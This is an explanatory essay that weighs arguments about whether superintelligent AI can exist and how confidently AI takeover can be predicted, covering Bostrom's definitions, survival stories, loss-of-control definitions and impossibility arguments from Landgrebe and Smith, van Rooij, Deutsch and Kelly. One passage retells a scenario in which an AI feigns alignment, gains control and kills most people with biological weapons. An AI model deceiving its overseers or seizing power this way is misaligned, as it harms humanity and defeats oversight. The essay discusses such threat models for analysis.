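# Is superintelligent AI impossible, and how sound are confident predictions of AI takeover?

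## What is meant by superintelligence and by AI takeover

Superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) system that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains. An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes, whether or not people survive. Since the 1960s, some mathematicians, philosophers and engineers have argued that people could build superintelligence, and some of them fear that a takeover would follow. Some critics hold that superintelligence cannot exist, while others accept that it might but object to how confidently forecasters predict a takeover.

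### An argument in two premises

*AI Survival Stories*, a philosophy paper by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), reduces the case for alarm to two premises. The power premise is that AI systems will become extremely powerful. The destruction premise is that if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive must expect at least one premise to fail, and the paper groups the ways this could happen into four "survival stories". The power premise fails if the science proves too hard (a technical plateau) or if humanity bans the research (a cultural plateau). The destruction premise fails if powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity (alignment) or if people can reliably detect and disable the systems that would (oversight). The paper later uses the four stories to estimate P(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will destroy or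 permanently disempower humanity.

Critics who call superintelligence impossible dispute the power premise. So does the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who doubts that enlarging today's language models will produce general intelligence. Some critics reject the single scale of intelligence, the assumption that one number can rank every kind of mind and project its improvement. They mostly dispute the power premise too, because it relies on such projections.

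The destruction premise also has opponents. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2024 interview in which the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said she did not believe a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values. Some people who work on AI safety also doubt the premise. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a survey hostile to the sceptics, cites a 2019 interview in which the safety researcher Rohin Shah gave a 90% chance of things going well by default. Shah expected AI systems to fail in survivable ways first, and developers to learn from those failures.

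Cappelen and colleagues call any system "extremely powerful" if it has the capabilities needed to threaten humanity's survival, and they do not think that this requires superintelligence. They describe a future in which millions of AIs of roughly human ability run large parts of the economy and the weapons systems, and come into strategic conflict with people. A proof that superintelligence is impossible would not rule out this route, which they call "supernumerosity".

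### Definitions of superintelligence

The idea of superintelligence is older than the word. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good, a British mathematician, concluded that such a machine would design better ones and set off an "intelligence explosion", the process that later writers call recursive self-improvement. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. He put its value at a "megakeynes", a million times the worth of the economist John Maynard Keynes to the world, but said it was uncertain whether that value would be positive or negative.

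The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the modern definition of superintelligence. His paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) is similarly broad, requiring a system to greatly exceed human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. This definition doesn't need a single scale of intelligence, because a system that beats the best people in every field is ahead however one weighs the fields. Ranking a system that leads in some fields and trails in others does require a single scale, as does plotting progress from today's models to future ones.

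Bostrom also compares the machine with individual people, even the best ones, rather than with institutions. A machine could outthink every general and every scientist one at a time and still face armies and laboratories that pool the work of millions. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's introduction to extinction risk, uses a stricter definition, under which a superintelligence substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic and military ones. This definition already includes much of the step from intelligence to power. Someone who showed that a system could meet Bostrom's definition would still have to show that it could go on to meet this one.

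The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing system, and it does best on work that can be split into parallel parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, much as people can do tasks that other animals cannot. The guide compares the three forms to a baker baking a cake faster, baking more cakes and baking better ones.

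These forms scale differently. Someone working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would find it only slightly sooner than one. Unlike speed and headcount, quality has no natural unit, and the guide acknowledges that it is not obvious how one would multiply it by a factor. An objection to measuring intelligence therefore applies most strongly to the quality form and much less to the other two. Bostrom also thinks that each form could eventually bring about the others, which would give all three the same "indirect reach" even though each is directly good at different tasks.

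AI in late 2026 was far beyond the chatbots many readers picture. In 2022 critics could still point out that GPT-2 and GPT-3, early language models from OpenAI, could not work out how many trophies are on a table when someone adds one to two. By October 2026 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander could cite an internal OpenAI model, just beyond GPT-6, that had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, adds that the best models at translation are also the best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without training aimed at those skills. He still writes of AI exceeding human intelligence as something yet to happen, and how soon it might happen is in dispute. Williams (2026), in the November essay *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, reports that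 many people in the field expect AI to automate most of the work of building better AI within a few years, and to reach superintelligence quickly after that.

### Takeover, extinction and loss of control

Cappelen and colleagues distinguish four of the futures that "doom" can refer to, and count three of them as the destruction of humanity. The definition of takeover given at the start groups the same four differently.

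| Outcome | What happens | Destruction, for Cappelen and colleagues? | An AI takeover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Human life ends completely | Yes | Only if AI systems have taken control |
| Near-extinction | The population falls drastically for thousands of years | Yes | Only if AI systems have taken control |
| Loss of autonomy | AI systems are so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices | Yes | Yes, if lasting and unwanted |
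| Loss of control | AI systems hold political power, but people may keep much freedom in private life | No | Yes, if lasting and unwanted |

Humanity could therefore survive an AI takeover. Cappelen and colleagues imagine AI systems that seize the world's government but otherwise let people flourish, and they classify this as a form of alignment. Humanity could also go extinct without a takeover if people misused AI, for example to make a lethal pathogen. Swoboda and colleagues distinguish this danger from that of AI systems that pursue goals of their own.

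The two outcomes can also happen in sequence, as they do in "AI 2027", a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025 with Alexander as a co-author. The psychologist Steven Pinker, a critic of such forecasts, quotes a version of one of its endings in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). In that version, an AI waits until its alignment looks solved and presides over cures for most diseases and an end to poverty. It spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories, then kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. By then, humanity has already lost the power to stop it. Evidence that AI systems might gain such power is relevant to the earlier stage, but explaining why they would go on to exterminate people requires a further argument.

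"Loss of control" has a looser sense in law and policy. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed definitions of the term and found no consensus. Read literally, a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would cover a system that merely behaves contrary to its instructions. In the Gladstone Action Plan, a 2024 policy report, the term applies only to an AI so capable that it escapes all human efforts to contain its impact. Definitions also differ on whether people could regain control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio and colleagues, 2026) appears to leave this open, since ASIS International, an association of security professionals, summarises it as saying that recovery could be costly or even impossible.

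Stix and colleagues propose three grades of loss of control, based on how severe an event is and how hard it is to stop. A "deviation" does some harm and is easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can still contain it. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, with extinction as the standard case. They exclude human disempowerment as too uncertain, so a permanent takeover that kills no one has no clear place in their scheme.

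Loose wording makes probabilities hard to compare. Bensinger and colleagues quote two figures from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks: a 10% chance that AI will "wipe out humanity in the next 20 years", and a risk of "more than 50%" for "the existential threat". These figures don't necessarily conflict, since the higher one has no deadline and may cover more than extinction. Swoboda and colleagues found that writers on both sides use "existential", "catastrophic" and "extreme" interchangeably. They would reserve "existential risk" for extinction, while Cappelen and colleagues apply it to three outcomes. A 10% existential risk is more alarming if the term means only extinction.

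### Three meanings of "impossible"

People who call superintelligence impossible may mean that the concept is incoherent. Cappelen and colleagues take this challenge from the philosopher David Chalmers. Intelligence involves learning, reasoning, language use, creativity and more, and these capacities may not add up to one property with a definite magnitude. If they don't, it is unclear what "more intelligent than any human" means. Because this objection is about meaning, no experiment can answer it, but a coherent example can. Cappelen and colleagues use Bostrom's example of a being that has exactly a human's thoughts but computes a trillion times faster. The description makes sense, and it would be odd to deny that such a being outperforms people. However, the example only shows that superintelligence in speed is coherent, not that "quality" has a clear meaning.

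"Impossible" may instead mean that physics, mathematics or the theory of computation forbids superintelligence, as physics forbids a perpetual-motion machine. This argument needs a limit that applies to machines and lies close to human level, because a ceiling far above the human brain would leave ample room for superintelligence. Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually but maintains that nobody has a compelling reason to place the ceiling just short of human ability. Bostrom's hardware comparison suggests that raw speed, at least, is not the obstacle. According to *Superintelligence 5*, he puts electronic components at ten million times the speed of neurons, with communication between them about two million times faster. Faster parts do not guarantee better thought, however, so these figures do not rule out other kinds of limit.

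Often "impossible" means only that no known method leads to superintelligence. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy attribute a version of this view to the writer Erik Larson, who argues that the field neglects the hard work needed for artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human breadth) in favour of practical applications. Other critics expect developers to run short of human-written data. These objections depend on the state of engineering when they are made, so a new method can overturn them. Cappelen and colleagues, who ask whether humanity will survive over thousands of years, reply that such doubts may apply more to the next few decades than to that longer period. The reply is fair, but a delay of several decades would still refute anyone who predicts a takeover by 2035.

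### Doubting the forecast without claiming impossibility

A critic can drop all three claims and still hold that confident prediction of a takeover is unwarranted. Such a critic would dispute statements like that of Bensinger and colleagues, who write that if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". Because this statement is conditional and concerns the destruction premise, someone who thought superintelligence was centuries away could accept it. On capability, Williams similarly separates the direction in which AI is heading from the speed and scale of the change, and a critic may accept the direction but dispute the rest. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) calls most of the doom scenarios preposterous, though under a headline acknowledging that the dangers of AI are real.

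Alexander's views show how much answers to the questions can differ. He expects AI to surpass human intelligence and helped to write a scenario that ends in extinction, yet Pinker reports his probability that AI will extinguish humanity as between one in five and one in three. Someone could reach a probability in that range by giving the power premise 80% and, if it holds, the destruction premise 30%, since 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, or 24%. A 90% forecast requires much higher probabilities, since even 95% for each premise yields only just over 90%.

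Cappelen and colleagues argue that thinking in survival stories shifts the burden of proof to the sceptic, who must now explain how humanity will survive. This works against a sceptic who calls the risk negligible, because that view requires the survival stories, taken together, to be almost certain. It has little force against someone who puts the risk at 24%. A forecaster who puts the risk at 90% must likewise show that all the ways of surviving, including the four stories, have a combined chance of no more than 10%.

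## Arguments that superintelligence cannot be built

Most people who say nobody can build superintelligence argue that even artificial general intelligence (AGI) is impossible. If machines can't match people across the range of human abilities, they can't greatly exceed them either. Two such arguments draw on mathematics, one about the models that computers run and the other about the difficulty of learning human behaviour from examples. The physicist David Deutsch, by contrast, expects AGI but denies that any mind could be of a higher kind than the human mind. Other critics cite the limits of physics and hardware, or the lack of any known method.

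### Complex systems and the models computers run

Landgrebe and Smith (2025) argue in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that AGI is mathematically impossible. Jobst Landgrebe is an entrepreneur in AI and biomedicine, and Barry Smith is a philosopher. They first published the book in 2022 and defended its argument against critics in an October 2026 paper, *Why machines will still not rule the world*.

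Some critics argue that no computer, however fast, can reproduce what human intelligence does. Their first premise is that human intelligence is a capacity of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings. The second is that nobody can construct an adequate mathematical model of such a system. The third is that computers execute algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.

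In Landgrebe and Smith's technical sense, a complex system exchanges energy with its surroundings, stays out of equilibrium, behaves differently in different contexts and evolves, so that no fixed set of variables describes it for long. A machine with thousands of parts may be complicated without being complex in this sense, because explicit equations describe what it does. Landgrebe and Smith grant that scientists build useful partial models of complex systems, and they count language models among those partial models. They deny only that anyone could model the total behaviour of such a system.

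They support the second premise with the idea of ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking across many cases. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble from Ole Peters's work on economics. Each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average of the two is 1.05, so the expected value of a stake grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins half the rounds multiplies the stake by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 every two rounds, and so loses about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, the expected value of a $100 stake is about $13,000, while the typical player has about 52 cents.

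A machine learning algorithm adjusts a model until it makes few errors on a sample of past data. Statistical theory guarantees that the model will do well on new data only if they come from the same distribution as the old. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life keeps producing situations that no past distribution contained, so a low error rate on past data does not guarantee a low error rate in the future.

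That is correct, but a model can perform well without a guarantee that it will. Mathematics can also describe at least some non-ergodic processes, since two lines of arithmetic describe the gamble completely. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the gamble is simpler than real complex systems, which in their view lack recurring patterns. Their case therefore depends on the claim that the world has too little regularity for a machine to learn from. Yet they also hold that the human brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they define intelligence as this ability. Every brain got its abilities from a finite evolutionary past and a finite childhood in the same unpredictable world. Landgrebe and Smith need to explain why a similarly finite process could not give machines these abilities.

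Their reason is that a machine can run only the models that people write or that optimisation finds, and that no such model captures a mind. This assumes that a machine must model a mind to match what it can do. Existing AI systems count against that assumption, because they beat people at board games, predict protein structures and drive cars through crowded streets without containing a model of the brain of a grandmaster, biochemist or driver. City traffic is also open-ended, full of people reacting to one another.

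Landgrebe and Smith reply that intelligent behaviour needs the whole system, since intoxication or disease in part of the brain already impairs it. This is good evidence about brains, but it doesn't show that a machine would have to work the same way. A digital watch keeps time without gears, even though a mechanical watch stops when it loses one. Their argument is strongest for conversation, where no fixed rules define success and the speakers' intentions keep shifting. Even there, two people may answer the same remark differently and both answer well. To converse well, a machine needs only one good answer, which is a much weaker requirement than predicting what a particular person would say.

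Some opponents of Landgrebe and Smith argue from physics that a computer could simulate a brain. The Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, which Deutsch proposed in 1985, holds that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system, and a brain is such a system. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the principle is a conjecture, and that simulating a brain would require the equations and starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody can measure. They add that even a perfect simulation would yield only one course of events and would not predict an open environment.

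The last of these answers is weak, because one course of events in a simulated brain is a person thinking, and such a simulation would cope with surprises as well as the original brain does. The point about measurement is stronger, but Landgrebe and Smith make a large concession when they write that they do not claim a complex system's dynamics are "uncomputable once known", only that nobody can obtain the relevant models. Their argument is then about what people can find out rather than what mathematics forbids. To support the word "never", they would have to show that no future method could find an adequate model, but they mainly express confidence that none could. *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, a reader's review on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, also concludes that it is an open question whether some mathematics could fully model complex systems.

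Landgrebe and Smith also dispute the evidence from benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. They cite OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. OpenAI examined 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently, and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. Leading models could also reproduce some of the reference solutions, a sign that these had leaked into the training data. The leaks inflate scores, but some of the flaws lower them because the tests rejected working solutions. Landgrebe and Smith accept that such audits do not show that models lack the capability.

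They do make one testable prediction, that machines will fail on sequences of symbols that are missing from their training material. The Navier–Stokes solution that Alexander cites is strong evidence against this, because no published solution existed for the model to copy.

### A theorem about learning from human behaviour

Landgrebe and Smith offer no proof that human behaviour is unlearnable. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues attempt one in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They assume that human cognition is a form of computation, so some algorithm for it exists. They claim that nobody could find that algorithm, or even a rough approximation to it, by learning from data in a realistic amount of time.

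The claim belongs to computational complexity theory, which studies how quickly the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, n, and intractable otherwise. For an input of size 100, a method that needs n² steps takes 10,000 steps, while one that needs 2ⁿ steps takes about 10³⁰.

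Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data and may use any learning method, present or future. She can draw as many examples as she has time for, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. Her task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program within a given size limit that behaves roughly like a human.

They define "roughly" very loosely. Let B be the set of all possible behaviours, and B(s) the set of behaviours that people might display in situation s. A program that picked at random would choose a human-like behaviour with probability |B(s)|/|B|. Ingenia's program must beat that probability by a margin that may shrink as situations become more complicated, but no faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. She also need not succeed every time, as long as her chance of success shrinks no faster than that.

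The proof is a reduction, which shows that a new problem is hard by showing that anyone who could solve it quickly could also solve an old problem quickly. If the old problem has no fast solution, the new one can't have one either. In the old problem used here, called Perfect-vs-Chance, the solver receives random examples, each a string of n zeros and ones with a label of zero or one. The solver must decide whether a small, efficient program predicts every label or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss, given a promise that one of the two is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable under standard assumptions in the field.

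Now suppose that Ingenia had a fast learning method. Someone could run it many times on the labelled strings, treating each string as a situation and each label as a behaviour, then test the resulting programs on fresh examples and keep the best one. If that program beat a coin toss, a perfect predictor must exist, and if it didn't, the labels were almost certainly unpredictable. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which Hirahara's result rules out. So no fast learning method exists, which means AI-by-Learning is intractable. The paper calls this result the Ingenia Theorem.

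Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from it that any AI system engineers produce in the next few decades will be a "decoy", wrong in exponentially many situations however human it seems. They attribute the apparent success of current systems to loose testing, and cite cases in which stricter tests exposed differences from people.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the error in the step that feeds the labelled strings to Ingenia's method. In Perfect-vs-Chance, the examples may come from any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. Human behaviour follows a particular, highly structured distribution. For example, a person's chess moves obey the rules of chess, and the scenes that people respond to have the regularities of natural images. A method that learned human behaviour might fail completely on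 arbitrary strings. It would then not solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and there would be no contradiction.

The theorem can therefore be read in two ways, and neither supports the conclusion van Rooij and colleagues draw. If Ingenia's method must work on every distribution, the proof is valid, but it shows only that no method can efficiently learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. If the method need only work on human behaviour, the conclusion would be important, but the proof doesn't establish it.

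Guerzhoy points out that the proof uses no facts about people, so every step still follows if "human behaviour" is replaced with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known collection. The proof would then show that no computer can feasibly learn to classify those photographs, but a neural network learned to do so in 2012. He adds that the same reasoning would make even telling dark images from bright ones intractable.

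*10 quick takes about AGI* explains that a hardness result rules out a fast method that works on every instance of a problem. A particular instance may still have a regularity that someone can exploit, or there may be a way to avoid solving the problem.

One could try to repair the proof by finding a part of human behaviour that really is unlearnable. For example, people can encrypt a message by hand with a secret key, and no learner without the key could predict the result. But no other person without the key could predict it either, so failing at this task does not put a machine below human level. Guerzhoy thinks a successful repair would need a precise mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has. It would also have to deal with inductive biases, the assumptions built into a learning method that suit it to some kinds of data. Networks designed for images learn them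 easily because their structure fits how images work, and some unknown design might fit human behaviour in the same way.

Van Rooij and colleagues present their result as a lower bound, arguing that real engineers have worse data than Ingenia and so face a harder task. Guerzhoy answers that the formal problem is easier than the real one in some respects but may be harder in another, since it requires success on arbitrary distributions. He does not claim to have shown that AGI is achievable, and it could be impossible even if the proof is flawed.

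Even a sound version of the theorem would not rule out superintelligence, because the theorem is about imitating people, and a machine could surpass people at science or strategy while imitating them badly. Ingenia's program succeeds when it does something that a person might do, so a chess program that found a winning move no human would consider would count as a failure.

### Universal explainers

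Unlike the previous two arguments, Deutsch's accepts that AGI is possible. Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, a report of one of Deutsch's talks, summarises his view that AGI is inevitable but very hard, with no sign that it is imminent. He also holds that progress in today's AI is not progress towards AGI. His challenge to superintelligence comes from *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), which argues that humans are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that anyone can explain.

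A universal computer can run any program if it has enough time and memory, so no other computer can do a kind of calculation that it can't. Deutsch thinks minds are similar. People create knowledge by guessing at explanations and criticising the guesses, and he thinks this process could eventually reach any explanation. On this view, a machine might reach an explanation sooner, but it could never understand something that people in principle couldn't.

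This conflicts with a familiar comparison, in which a superintelligence would be to people what people are to chimpanzees, who will never understand quantum theory. Deutsch replies that if people lack only speed or memory, they can get more of both from computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper.

The step from computing to explaining is doubtful, because a universal computer runs whatever program someone gives it, whereas an explainer has to come up with the explanation. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of its writer, who could have learned the symbol manipulations of Boolean logic in kindergarten and so carried out any computation step by step, with no idea why he was doing it. A reader's comment on the post adds that if some explanations were beyond human thought, no human could name one. Our failure to find an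 example is therefore poor evidence that there are none.

Others object that universality has little to do with how well anyone thinks in practice. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) points out that all universal computers can in theory run the same programs, but real ones have finite speed and memory and differ greatly in what they can do. Dwarkesh Patel raised a similar objection about people when he spoke to Deutsch on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Between 21% and 24% of Americans in a national literacy survey scored at the lowest level, where people struggle to total a bank deposit slip, and Patel asked whether they too could have created the theory of quantum computing. A survey of what people can do now cannot refute Deutsch's universality, because it concerns what a mind could do with unlimited time and the right knowledge. For the same reason, we can infer little from universality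 about who would win a contest held this year.

Even if Deutsch is right that a machine could differ from people only in speed and memory, it could still be superintelligent by Bostrom's definition, which depends on performance. A machine that thought like a capable scientist but a thousand times faster would get through a forty-year career in about fifteen days. It would meet the definition if it began with the abilities of the best people in each field. People could in principle understand everything it discovered, but they would need decades to work through two weeks of its output. In a conflict, they would gain little from being able to understand its plans afterwards. Deutsch's argument therefore applies only to one version of "quality" superintelligence, in which a machine has thoughts that people could never follow, and not to the speed or collective forms.

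People might add the same speed and memory to their own minds. Patel doubts that this would be easy, and it would protect people only if it came before the fast machines or soon after them. Deutsch is also unalarmed because he regards AGIs as people and thinks that shackling their thoughts would be slavery. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he pleads for an AGI to be left free to conjecture, according to the editor's introduction to the essay. These views are about how such minds would behave and how we should treat them, so they concern the destruction premise rather than the power premise.

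### Limits of physics and limits of hardware

Even if faster machines are enough for superintelligence, physics might not allow machines that fast. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated the limit on computing speed in *Ultimate Physical Limits to Computation* (2000). Quantum mechanics restricts how fast any system can change from one distinguishable state to another. A system with energy E can make at most 2E/πħ such changes a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. By E = mc², a kilogram of matter contains about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, so it can perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

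Estimates for the brain are far lower. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith reviewed several estimation methods and concluded that between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second would probably be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, with 10¹⁵ more likely than not to suffice. Lloyd's limit for the mass of a brain, about 1.4 kilograms, is more than thirty powers of ten above these estimates.

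Nobody will build a computer that comes near Lloyd's limit, because it would have to turn its entire mass into energy for computing. The energy needed to erase information gives a more realistic comparison. At body temperature, erasing one bit takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, a minimum known as Landauer's limit. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which is enough for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. If each operation erased a thousand bits, a 20-watt machine could still perform about 7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, some 70 times the top of Carlsmith's range. Machines can also use more than 20 watts. A 100-megawatt data centre draws as much power as five million brains. So no known physical limit on computation lies near the human level.

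Engineering limits apply long before the fundamental limits of physics. Tim Dettmers, a researcher known for making large models run on modest hardware, based his argument on them in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025). A chip has to move data as well as process it, and he holds that moving data becomes the main constraint as processing becomes more efficient. He says that the performance of graphics processors relative to their cost peaked around 2018, and that later gains came from one-off changes, such as less precise arithmetic, that engineers cannot repeat indefinitely. He also claimed that steady progress needs exponentially growing resources, and concluded that scaling had perhaps one or two years left.

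Dettmers may be right about graphics processors, and his deadline has not yet passed, but his title claims more than his evidence supports. The brain shows that hardware can be far more efficient than today's. Today's chips may also already compute fast enough. An Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip released in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second on roughly 700 watts. If Carlsmith's central figure is correct, one such chip already has the processing speed of a brain, at 35 times the power. On that view, the chip still lacks the right software and perhaps the memory to hold it.

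### No known route

A more modest objection is that the software for superintelligence is missing. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport argues that nobody has any idea how to create a superintelligent machine. He thinks many key innovations are still missing and that enlarging language models won't supply them. Newport was responding to employees of the AI company Anthropic who had said the day before that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years.

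Newport's essay leaves open whether superintelligent systems can be built, although the headline suggests they cannot. He writes that "we don't even know if they're possible". His argument is about methods, and it supports a fair demand that anyone who expects superintelligence within a few years give some account of how it will happen by then.

The companies do have an account, which is that AI systems will take over the work of building better AI systems. Newport dismisses this as a "warmed-over version" of an idea that futurists have promoted since the 1960s, a reference to Good's intelligence explosion. An idea's age is no evidence against it. When Good wrote in 1965, no machine could write a useful program on request, while Newport himself describes AI agents that millions of software developers now use with few problems. His short essay names no specific obstacle, so it doesn't settle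 the empirical question of whether such agents can speed up AI research enough to reach superintelligence.

A weaker form of his objection still holds. No one can currently write down the steps from a language model to a superintelligence, as an engineer can for building a larger bridge. This is a good reason to distrust precise dates for its arrival. But developers have often found out what a larger language model could do only after training it, so the lack of a plan is also a poor guide to how far off superintelligence is. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, a forum post in the spirit of Deutsch, goes further. It accepts that nothing in physics rules out AGI, but compares the hope that minds will emerge from scaling to the old belief in spontaneous generation. The comparison assumes what it needs to prove, namely that scaling improves only pattern recognition and that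 explanation is something else.

### The brain as an existence proof

A simple reply to all claims that AGI is impossible is that general intelligence already exists in the human brain. *Why no AGI?* (2015), a post on the blog Conscious Entities, remarks that if the brain does it, it seems natural that a machine must be able to do it too. The brain is about 1.4 kilograms of matter, runs on less power than most light bulbs once used, and can learn languages and prove theorems, so no law of nature can forbid matter from doing these things.

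The reply works best against arguments that would rule out brains as well as machines. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) applies it to claims of intractability. Evolution is a physical process, and it produced organisms with human-level language. If producing such organisms is computationally intractable, then either something extraordinarily improbable happened on Earth or the standard assumptions about which problems are intractable are false. It could have been a fluke that we observe only because creatures without language could not ask about it. Guerzhoy admits that this explanation is logically consistent but finds it the less attractive option.

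The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that human thought goes beyond what any ordinary computer can do. He starts from Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Penrose believes that human mathematicians can see that such statements are true. If he were right, the brain would prove that matter can think without proving that a computer can. But human mathematicians make mistakes and have no guarantee that their reasoning is consistent, so it is doubtful that they have the ability he describes. Nor has anyone shown that the brain contains a process that computers cannot simulate.

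Landgrebe and Smith can also accept the brain as proof that a solution exists, because they are materialists who object only that nobody will obtain the necessary models. Evolution found that solution once, through a blind search that took billions of years and used a whole planet. Engineers can search more deliberately and can study the brain itself, but its existence doesn't show how long they will need.

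No one has ever examined a mind above the human level. The usual argument that such minds are possible starts from the limits on the human brain. A baby's head must pass through the birth canal, the body must feed the brain, and nerve signals are far slower than electronic ones. Machines face none of these limits. It would be a strange coincidence if evolution, working under them, had stopped exactly at the highest level of intelligence that physics allows.

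That argument makes it unlikely that AI can't surpass the human level, but it doesn't show what kinds of intelligence are possible beyond that level. If a computer could do everything one brain does, faster hardware would produce speed superintelligence and more copies would produce collective superintelligence, but neither would necessarily produce quality superintelligence.

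## The argument that intelligence is not a single quantity

Critics of the idea that intelligence is a single quantity can accept that machines may match people at any particular task. They object to combining abilities at different tasks into one quantity, and to predicting how far that quantity will rise.

### Kelly's case against the ladder

The technology writer Kevin Kelly made this objection in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium in 2017. He identified five assumptions behind takeover scenarios and thought that no evidence supported any of them. He proposed five "heresies" in their place, which he considered better supported.

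| Assumption Kelly finds in takeover scenarios | Kelly's "heresy" |
|---|---|
| AI is already getting smarter than people, at an exponential rate | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no meaning |
| People will give AI a general-purpose intelligence like their own | Human minds are not general-purpose, and AI minds won't be either |
| Engineers can make human intelligence in silicon | Cost will limit the imitation of human thought in other materials |
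| Intelligence can grow without limit | The dimensions of intelligence are finite |
| A superintelligence could solve most of our problems | Intelligence is only one factor in progress |

Most of Kelly's case rests on the claim that intelligence has many dimensions. He objects to a graph in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that places animals, ordinary people and geniuses along one line, as if intelligence were a single quantity like loudness. On such a graph, AI overtakes people just by continuing to improve. Kelly compares the graph to the old ladder of evolution, which placed fish below reptiles and reptiles below mammals. Biologists have abandoned that ladder because every living species has an equally long ancestry. Kelly argues that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence either, since each is good at different things. A squirrel can remember for years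 where it hid several thousand acorns, which is far beyond human memory.

Kelly expects AI to develop in the same way, into many kinds of mind that are "extra-human" rather than superhuman. Calculators and search engines already beat people at arithmetic and recall. He doubts that any one system will beat people at everything, because engineers always face trade-offs, and a device that does many jobs does each less well than a specialised one. Even after two centuries of industry, no single machine outperforms an average person at every physical task, although machines as a class outperform the human body.

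A machine of fixed size and cost faces trade-offs, but a larger or better-designed machine can improve in several respects at once. A modern laptop is faster than a desktop computer from 1990, stores more and weighs less. A system can also pass each job to a specialised program. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence doesn't specify how the system works inside, so a collection of specialised programs under common direction could satisfy it. Kelly himself expects engineers to combine different kinds of thinking into complex "societies of mind".

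Kelly also wrote that the resources going into AI were growing exponentially but its performance was not. When he asked the inventor Ray Kurzweil for evidence to the contrary, Kurzweil replied that AI advances by levels, each of which takes exponentially more computing and complexity. Kelly was judging the AI of 2017, so his claim can't settle how fast AI is improving now, though his argument about dimensions does not go out of date in the same way.

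Despite the word "myth" in his title, Kelly concedes at the end that he could be wrong and that someone might discover a universal measure of intelligence. He puts the chance of superhuman AI above zero and compares it to the chance of an asteroid strike, which deserves some preparation but should not govern policy.

### Pinker's account of intelligence as a mechanism

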